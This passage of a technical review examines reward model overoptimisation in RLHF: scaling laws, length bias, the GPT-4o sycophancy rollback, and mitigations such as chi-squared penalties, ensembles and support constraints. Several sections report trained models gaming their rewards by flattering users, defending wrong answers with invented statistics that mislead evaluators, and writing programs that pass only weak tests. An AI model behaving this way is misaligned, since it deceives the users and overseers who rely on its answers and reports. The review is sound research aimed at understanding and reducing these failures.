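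The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and statistical tests could not distinguish between the two formulas. With noisy labels, the curve without the square root fitted that proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, the tests did favour the square root for both larger proxies. The choice of formula matters for extrapolation, because raising the dataset from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the earlier improvement with the square root and 74% without it.

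The datasets grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest covered only two prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about any other response, but reward models are useful because they generalise, and every response in the test was new to them. The good fit therefore supports the shape of the law more than the explanation behind it.

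Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in any of their tests. They used best-of-$n$ and exponential tilting, which takes the same 8,192 responses and gives higher-scoring ones more weight, following the formula for RLHF's optimal policy. Both methods can only choose among responses that the starting policy has already produced. Best-of-$n$ over 8,192 responses moves 8 nats from the starting policy, and no reweighting of the pool can exceed 9. The DPO policies in Song, Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments had moved between 45 and 69 nats. It is unknown whether the law holds for a policy that learns to write responses its starting version would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues leave both policy training and human preferences to future work.

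### Decline without a reward model

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of their policies follows a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used the losses from DPO, IPO and SLiC, the last of which stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is large enough. For each loss, they tried seven values of the KL coefficient and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

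For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept increasing. Overfitting from repeated examples can't explain this early decline, because the policies had not yet seen any example twice.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of the divergence, fitted about equally well, and that is the shape of the best-of-$n$ law. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall as $d$ grows, but they don't show that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-$n$.

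Model size had a much larger effect than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter policy moved further from its starting point than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The larger policy overoptimised less, and with IPO its true quality declined little or not at all. The two findings can be reconciled because the policy's probabilities in DPO are also the implicit reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in both studies.

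Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward, and found the strongest relationship in the smallest model and under the tightest KL constraints. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline, so the policies also exploited other features.

The training statistics gave little help in choosing when to stop training. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. The probability of preferred responses commonly falls during DPO training, but win rates first rose as it fell and then declined, so the fall alone was not a reliable sign of worsening quality.

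Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the same freedom in the loss that lets DPO raise the probability of responses nobody compared. They demonstrated it with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. After learning from three demonstrations and one comparison, the network shifted a substantial share of its probability onto sequences that appeared in neither. This happened with all three losses, although DPO's results varied considerably between runs. A single comparison is an extreme case, but preference datasets also cover only a tiny fraction of possible text.

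### What a gold reward model can stand in for

A gold model gives consistent labels at almost no cost, and it can score every intermediate policy. This makes it suitable for measuring one kind of error, the difference between a judge and a smaller model trained on a limited number of the judge's labels. Its natural use is comparing methods, reward model sizes or amounts of data.

The gold model should be much more complex than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually choose a much larger gold model to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. Gao and colleagues' gold model was only twice the size of their largest proxy, while Aouad and colleagues' was more than 17 times the size of theirs.

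Even a very large gold model does not capture the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention that labellers may choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. A gold model trained on such judgments would score this as a success.

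One of the paper's examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how a gold score can be wrong even when the answer is known. Among the first ten responses, the proxy, a 12-million-parameter model, gave its highest score to "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. By 100 responses, the proxy's top-scoring response was a confused description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Both models overrated this last answer, so optimisation only appeared to recover from its earlier mistake.

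The curves don't show errors that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models tend to be correlated, and their two models also had the same architecture. If both overrate a certain style, the gold reward keeps rising as the policy adopts it, even if people would have started to object. True quality could then peak before the gold reward does.

Anthropic avoided part of this problem by using human data. According to Lambert, it split its human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. It then optimised a policy against one model and scored the policy with both. A gap between the scores can reveal errors that come from the particular comparisons used to train the first model. But both halves came from the same labellers, so a bias they share would appear in both models and produce no gap.

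Gao and colleagues' gold model also always gave consistent labels, whereas human labellers often disagree. Aouad and colleagues added random noise, which makes labels less reliable but doesn't reproduce the systematic disagreements between groups of people.

In Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings, quality also rose and then fell, so the pattern is not an artefact of synthetic labels. The peak may come at a different KL divergence than in a synthetic experiment, so applying a stopping point from one setting to the other would require new human ratings. Gao and colleagues considered their models, the largest of which had 6 billion parameters, too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they expected that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

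## What has reward hacking looked like in trained language models?

A proxy reward can be too high for two reasons. The reward model may fail to predict which response people would prefer, or people may prefer a response that is not the better one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep the two apart by distinguishing the score used in training, the ratings of ordinary evaluators and the true reward. Write $h(x,y)$ for a score that would exactly reproduce people's choices and $R(x,y)$ for the true reward, both on the reward model's scale. Then

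$$r(x,y)-R(x,y)=\underbrace{r(x,y)-h(x,y)}_{\text{reward model error}}+\underbrace{h(x,y)-R(x,y)}_{\text{human error}}.$$

Suppose a wrong answer with a convincing argument has a true reward of 0, people's choices imply a score of 0.6, and the reward model gives it 0.9. Asking the same people about this answer would reveal that the reward model scores it 0.3 higher than they do, but not that their own score is 0.6 too high.

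Developers can also combine several reward signals badly. Each signal may measure what they intended, while the weighted total still favours the wrong response.

Poor extrapolation to unfamiliar responses is only one source of reward model error. To show that it caused a particular case of reward hacking, researchers would have to compare the exploited responses with the reward model's training data and check that the reward model made larger errors on responses unlike that data.

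### Longer answers

Researchers on several early RLHF projects noticed that responses grew longer during training, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the rise in reward came from length. They trained Llama-7B policies on three datasets: human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack Exchange), and dialogues with synthetic preferences (RLCD).

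Researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. A gain within a band can't come from a large change in length.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

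On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within length bands. The 0.02 figure is rough because few responses had similar lengths before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the policy's responses averaged 120 tokens, and 15% of the reward gain occurred within length bands. The Stack Exchange policy had less room to raise its reward by writing longer responses because they were already close to the length limit.

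Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so a response half that long scored 0.5. Language models used in place of human judges preferred the resulting policy's responses over the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. They preferred the responses of policies trained by PPO with the learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

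The judges may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also lowered its win rates on those datasets, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

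People mildly preferred longer responses, choosing the longer one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models relied on length much more heavily. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD. The reward models did not simply copy the labellers' bias, since WebGPT had the weakest bias in its data and the strongest in its reward model.

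Training records show that the reward models gave the two responses in most pairs nearly the same score. When they did make confident predictions, they usually favoured the longer response, even when it was the wrong choice. A small number of easy examples may therefore have taught them to rely on length.

It is less clear that the exploited responses were out of distribution. On all three datasets, PPO raised the average response length above the average in the preference data (on RLCD, 94 tokens compared with 45). But it is hard to tell from an average how many long responses the data contained. On WebGPT, reward scores were also strongly correlated with length on the starting model's own responses, before any PPO training. The problem therefore did not begin with extrapolation, though extrapolation may have made it worse.

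This bias still appears in later work, although it no longer accounts for most of the measured improvement. When Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with GRPO in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, responses became 36% longer for Qwen2.5-3B and 17% longer for Llama-3-8B. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval also rose, from 15.5% to 22.7% for Qwen and from 22.9% to 29.5% for Llama, so length alone does not explain the improvement. Much of the extra length still seems unnecessary, since Hong and colleagues' more robust reward model led to shorter responses that won more comparisons.

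### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about 24 hours.

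OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes, including some to memory and training data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

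An invented example shows how a change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest response scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.69. If they make up 50% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the first weighting multiplies the honest response's odds against the flattering one by about 33, and the second divides them by about 1,800.

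OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

Those reactions are evidence against poor extrapolation as the main cause. If the new signal had badly mispredicted what users would approve of, the trial should have gone worse. The signal appears to have predicted their immediate approval fairly well, but people can approve of flattery that does them no good. The episode therefore fits human error combined with badly weighted signals better than it fits reward model error.

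Users cannot rate each response during training, so a learned model presumably predicted their ratings, though OpenAI does not say so. Neither account discusses whether the flattering responses differed from the data the reward signals were based on.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

In the GPT-4o case, outsiders have to infer human error from OpenAI's description. Wen and colleagues measured it directly, using tasks with known answers.

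For question answering, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long. A policy based on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. They used PPO to train one policy against a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. They trained another against a reward model trained on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses.

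They then hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. The evaluators had three minutes to read the passage and argument and decide which answer was correct, without knowing which model had written the argument. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for an incorrect one.

A separate programming experiment used no learned reward model. The policy, based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

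| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for these questions | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chat reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, although training barely changed how often the policies were correct. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it failed. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the specialised reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

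The trained question-answering policies made more consistent arguments and supported them with selective or invented evidence. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, the policy defended the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money, with invented statistics about the benefit to the British and Australian economies. An evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model also invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

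Human error clearly contributed, because the same kinds of argument that earned high scores also misled people. The experiment does not establish how much reward model error also contributed. The specialised reward model was trained on judgments by evaluators who had no time limit, and the arguments they judged came from people and GPT-4, not the Llama policy. The policy's arguments were therefore new to the reward model in at least one respect, but its scores for them were not necessarily less accurate. If evaluators without a time limit rejected the arguments it scored highly, that would point to reward model error, whereas if they accepted them, the reward model would have reproduced a human weakness.

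Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. These policies' answers and programs became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the faulty rewards. This supports the view that the faulty rewards caused the original problem. However, the question-answering policy was not rewarded for its argument, so training did not push it to argue persuasively for either right or wrong answers. Evaluators often found its explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure".

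The programming result is different because the policy exploited weak tests, which can happen without any model of human preferences. In one case, a wrong program from the trained policy passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy's incorrect programs also tended to be harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. More thorough tests could fix this problem, but collecting more comparisons for a reward model would not.

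Wen and colleagues tried to detect these errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the policy trained with RLHF.

### Apologies and goblins

Huang, Xia and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed.

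A small bonus can cause this, just as a small scoring error made a rare bad response common in the earlier example. With InstructGPT's KL coefficient and all else equal, 0.2 extra points for apologising would raise the share of responses that apologise under the optimal policy from 0.1% to 96%.

The published case is a single example, with no human ratings or counts of apologies, so its cause is hard to determine. Labellers may have preferred apologetic responses in general, and the reward model may have copied that preference. Or they may have sensibly preferred apologies only when the model had to refuse a request, and the reward model may have extended that preference to prompts where it made no sense.

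Huang and colleagues compared the policy's hidden states for groups of exploited and normal responses. The average similarity was 0.67 within the exploited group, 0.75 within the normal group and 0.45 between them. The policy therefore represents the two kinds of response differently, as one would expect when their wording differs. The comparison did not include the reward model's training data, so it does not show whether the exploited responses were unlike that data.

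ChatGPT developed a similar habit. OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, which the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. After GPT-5.1 launched, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits after users complained about its overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for the check to include them.

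The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. OpenAI compared training responses to the same problem and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a model trained on human preferences or from another kind of grader. The individual scores were not obviously wrong, since the personality's instructions asked for playful language and a single goblin can be charming. The irritation came from seeing goblins repeatedly, and a reward that scores one response at a time cannot account for repetition across responses.

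The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. Model-generated text containing the creatures then entered the data for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. Because the policy generalised too broadly, to responses that the Nerdy reward never scored, a reward model that was more accurate on unfamiliar responses would not necessarily have prevented the spread.

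### Different causes need different repairs

Developers can correct a reward model's mistakes about what people want by collecting new comparisons or by changing how it learns from existing ones. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the preference data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer response was preferred as often as the shorter one. On Stack Exchange, this removed the correlation between length and score. The resulting policy's responses averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and were preferred to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, however, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy's responses were preferred 44% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

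A second method added pairs in which the preferred response answered the prompt and the rejected one answered a different prompt. This makes relevance matter more than length. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation with length to 0.35 without lowering accuracy, and the policy's outputs averaged 139 tokens instead of 230. They won 49% of comparisons with outputs from ordinary PPO, so the judges showed almost no preference for the longer outputs.

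Changing PPO instead of the reward model was less successful. Stronger KL penalties and rescaled rewards often shortened responses, but the responses were still longer than the starting model's. An explicit length penalty prevented the reward from improving on two of the three datasets. These changes made the reward model's preference for length harder for the policy to exploit, but did not remove it.

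When people's choices are mistaken, predicting them better would not help and could make matters worse, because the reward model would reproduce the mistakes more faithfully. Collecting new comparisons from equally hurried evaluators would not help either. The labels have to improve, which may require more time, relevant expertise or help checking claims. Wen and colleagues list several forms of assistance, including critiques written by language models and debates between them, but note that most studies had not tested these on subtle, misleading errors. To fix GPT-4o, OpenAI proposed giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to measure and takes longer to collect than a thumbs-up.

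Fixing a bad mixture of reward signals may not require new labels. Developers can lower a signal's weight or remove it, provided they have an evaluation that reveals the unwanted behaviour. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

Removing a faulty reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Employees testing that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, and the company had to add an instruction to suppress them.

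## Can training be confined to responses the reward model judges well?

Developers can restrain the policy instead of changing the reward model or its training data. This costs less than collecting new comparisons, and it should help if the reward model's worst errors are on responses unlike its training data. RLHF's KL penalty already restrains the policy in this way, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early. One weakness is that it only lightly penalizes making a very rare response common.

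### What a KL penalty allows

Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a billion. A new policy raises this to 5% and scales down all other probabilities to 95% of what they were. The KL divergence is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{10^{-9}}+0.95\log 0.95\approx 0.886-0.049\approx 0.84\text{ nats}.$$

The response is now 50 million times as likely. The KL penalty uses the logarithm of that factor, which is 17.7, and this response makes up only 5% of the policy's samples. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the penalty for the whole change is 0.017 points of average reward, so the change raises the objective if the reward model scores this response just 0.34 points above the others.

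Choosing the best of five responses gives nearly the same divergence, 0.81 nats, but makes no response more than five times as likely. The reward model's training data probably includes text like the responses that best-of-five selects, but almost certainly nothing like the one-in-a-billion response. The KL penalty is still about the same for both policies.

### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

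$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right).$$

For best-of-five, this is 0.89. For the policy that gives the rare response 5% of the time, it is 1.25 million.

The chi-squared divergence also limits how much the reward model's error can grow. Let $r$ be the reward model's score, $R$ the true reward and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. Rewriting the average over $\pi$ as an average over $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

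$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|r-R|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|r-R|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]\varepsilon}=\sqrt{(1+2D_{\chi^2})\,\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the average error is at most 0.017 points under best-of-five, but the limit under the other policy is 16 points, which is too high to offer any protection.

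The penalty also changes the shape of the optimal policy. With a KL penalty, the probability ratio grows exponentially with the score. With a chi-squared penalty, it grows in a straight line:

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-c(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores span one point and $\beta$ is 0.02, no response can become more than 51 times as likely as before. The corresponding limit for a KL penalty is about $5\times10^{21}$.

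In the earlier example, the reference model gives a bad response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores it 0.2 points too high relative to the rest. Training with a KL penalty at $\beta=0.02$ raises the probability of that response to 69%, but training with a chi-squared penalty at the same $\beta$ raises it only to 0.11%.

A KL penalty could hold the bad response to 0.11% too if $\beta$ were raised to about 0.083, but this would also hold back common responses. A good response that starts at 10% and scores 0.2 points above the rest would reach only 55%, whereas it reaches 100% under the chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.02$.

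More data does little to reduce the KL penalty needed to guard against reward model errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a safe response has a true reward of 0.5, and two rare responses have true rewards of 1 and 0. The rare responses are often missing from a dataset of $n$ comparisons, so the reward model may mistake one for the other. To stop the policy from preferring the response with zero reward to the safe one, the KL coefficient must exceed $1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.054 for 10,000 comparisons and still 0.027 for 100 million. The coefficient of a chi-squared penalty can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so a developer with more data can safely let the policy follow the reward model more closely.

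### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues' χPO adds the chi-squared penalty to DPO by replacing each $\log z$ in the loss with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks DPO's derivation. Training needs no additional model or sampling.

A Pythia model with one billion parameters was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. Each result is the average of three runs.

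| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, one pass with $\beta=0.05$, the two methods did about equally well. χPO mainly protects against training too long or choosing too small a $\beta$, though it too got worse after four passes. At the same $\beta$, it stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall.

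The experiment is preliminary and used no separate reward model. The theory also covers training with one, in which case $\beta\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is subtracted from each response's score. But estimates of this ratio from a few hundred samples could be as noisy as the whole-response importance ratios that PPO avoids.

### Ensembles

A probability ratio measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the reward model is wrong there. A more direct way to look for errors is to score each response with an ensemble of several reward models. If their scores disagree, at least one of the models must be wrong.

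Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, describe two ways to combine the scores of $k$ reward models, both of which Coste and colleagues developed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses the mean score minus a multiple of the variance:

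$$r_{\mathrm{worst}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad r_{\mathrm{weighted}}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

An invented example with four reward models and $\lambda=1$ compares the rules:

| Response | Four scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.4, 0.2, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

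B ranks above A by the mean but below A under both cautious rules, because the models' scores for B vary widely. C ranks highest under all three rules. If C is a bad response that all four models overrate, comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

Errors like this are likely when the members learn from the same comparisons. In the length example, four reward models fitted to short responses might have slopes between 0.74 and 0.76. They would agree closely on a 600-word response, scoring it between 4.4 and 4.6, although its true reward is −3. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

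Researchers have tried to make the reward models in an ensemble more varied by changing the random seed during pre-training as well as during reward model training. The models then start from different representations, but they all still learn from the same people's choices about the same responses. An ensemble can therefore expose errors caused by chance in training better than errors that come from the data.

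Ensembles also need more memory and computation. Using four 7-billion-parameter reward models instead of one raises the memory needed for the models in the PPO setup described earlier from 252 GB to 294 GB, and the computation from 20N to 26N operations per token. Developers must also train all four reward models.

Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed for reward models in 2024, avoids most of the computation needed to run several reward models. Developers train several models, then average their parameters to make one that scores each response in a single pass. Averaging can cancel some of the quirks of individual training runs. But developers can't measure disagreement with only one model, and it is likely to keep mistakes that all the original models share.

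### Uncertainty from a single reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues proposed a way to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. They object to ensembles because keeping several reward models in memory forces developers to use smaller ones, which resist overoptimisation less well. An ensemble built from LoRA adapters uses less memory, but every adapter still has to score every response.

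Their method uses the reward model's last hidden layer, which represents each prompt and response as a list of $d$ numbers, $e$. The score is $\hat w\cdot e$, where $\hat w$ contains the weights of the final layer. They assume that the representation is reliable, because it comes from pre-training on a huge amount of text, while the weights are uncertain because they depend on the preference data alone. The uncertainty of a score is

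$$U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{j}e_je_j^{\top},$$

where the sum covers every response in the reward model's training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the overall scale.

Suppose representations have two dimensions, and 10,000 training responses are at $(1,0)$ while ten are at $(0,1)$. Ignoring $\lambda$, a new response at $(1,0)$ has an uncertainty of $0.01b$, and one at $(0,1)$ has an uncertainty of $0.32b$. The second is 32 times as uncertain because the training data contain far fewer responses in its direction.

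The calculation requires little compute because the inverse of $M$ stays fixed throughout policy training. With $d=4{,}096$, it takes about 17 million multiplications per response, while running a 7-billion-parameter reward model takes about 7 billion per token.

Zhang and colleagues then train the policy against the worst final-layer weights that remain plausible, a method they call AdvPO. Let $g$ be the average representation of the policy's responses minus that of a set of acceptable reference answers. The objective is

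$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lVert w-\hat w\rVert_M\le b}\;w\cdot g-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad\text{where}\quad\min_{\lVert w-\hat w\rVert_M\le b} w\cdot g=\hat w\cdot g-b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g}.$$

Earlier methods subtracted a separate uncertainty penalty from each response's score. This is like assuming different worst-case weights for each response, although the reward model has only one set. Suppose a policy's two responses are equally likely and differ from the reference answers by $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Any error in the second weight that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount, so the error doesn't change the average score. AdvPO subtracts no penalty here, whereas penalising each difference separately would subtract $0.32b$ from both scores.

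AdvPO did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, in evaluations that involved human judges. Its uncertainty estimate also tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards during ordinary PPO training.

The formula for $U$ comes from a theorem about infinitely wide networks, and real reward models satisfy its assumptions only approximately. $U$ also can't distinguish between answers that the last layer represents similarly. If a padded answer is represented much like an informative one, it will look familiar and its score will look reliable.

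### Keeping to tokens that the training data support

Dai and colleagues try to define the region in which the reward model is reliable. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), keeps the reward model's original next-token layer alongside its scoring layer. During reward model training, the next-token layer learns to predict the responses in the preference data. BSPO treats a token $a_t$ as supported if this layer gives it a probability $q(a_t\mid s_t)$ above 0.0001, where $s_t$ is the preceding text.

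The restraint works through PPO's critic. BSPO changes what the critic learns to predict after an unsupported token:

$$\text{critic's target at }s_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\text{usual target}&\text{if }q(a_t\mid s_t)>10^{-4},\\[2pt]-15&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 before a token and −15 after it, the token gets a strongly negative advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. Supported tokens keep their usual targets, so the method doesn't lower the value of familiar responses the way a general penalty can. In theory, it converges to the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens.

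Dai and colleagues tested whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores. They collected the responses that ordinary PPO generated in three runs, paired each one with a response from the starting policy, and checked whether the proxy agreed with a gold model about which was better. It agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses and 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

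This is fairly direct evidence that reward models do worse on responses unlike their training data, although length could explain part of the difference. A response is classed as unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token, so longer responses are more likely to be. If each token had a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, 39% of 100-token responses would contain at least one, compared with 78% of 300-token responses. PPO's responses grew towards the length limit during training, and reward models often misjudge long responses.

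The main experiments used a gold model based on Llama3-8B, proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the starting policy. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended higher than that of PPO, PPO with a KL penalty and both kinds of four-model ensemble. Most of these alternatives overoptimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had begun to get worse.

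Another experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy at two points in training.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

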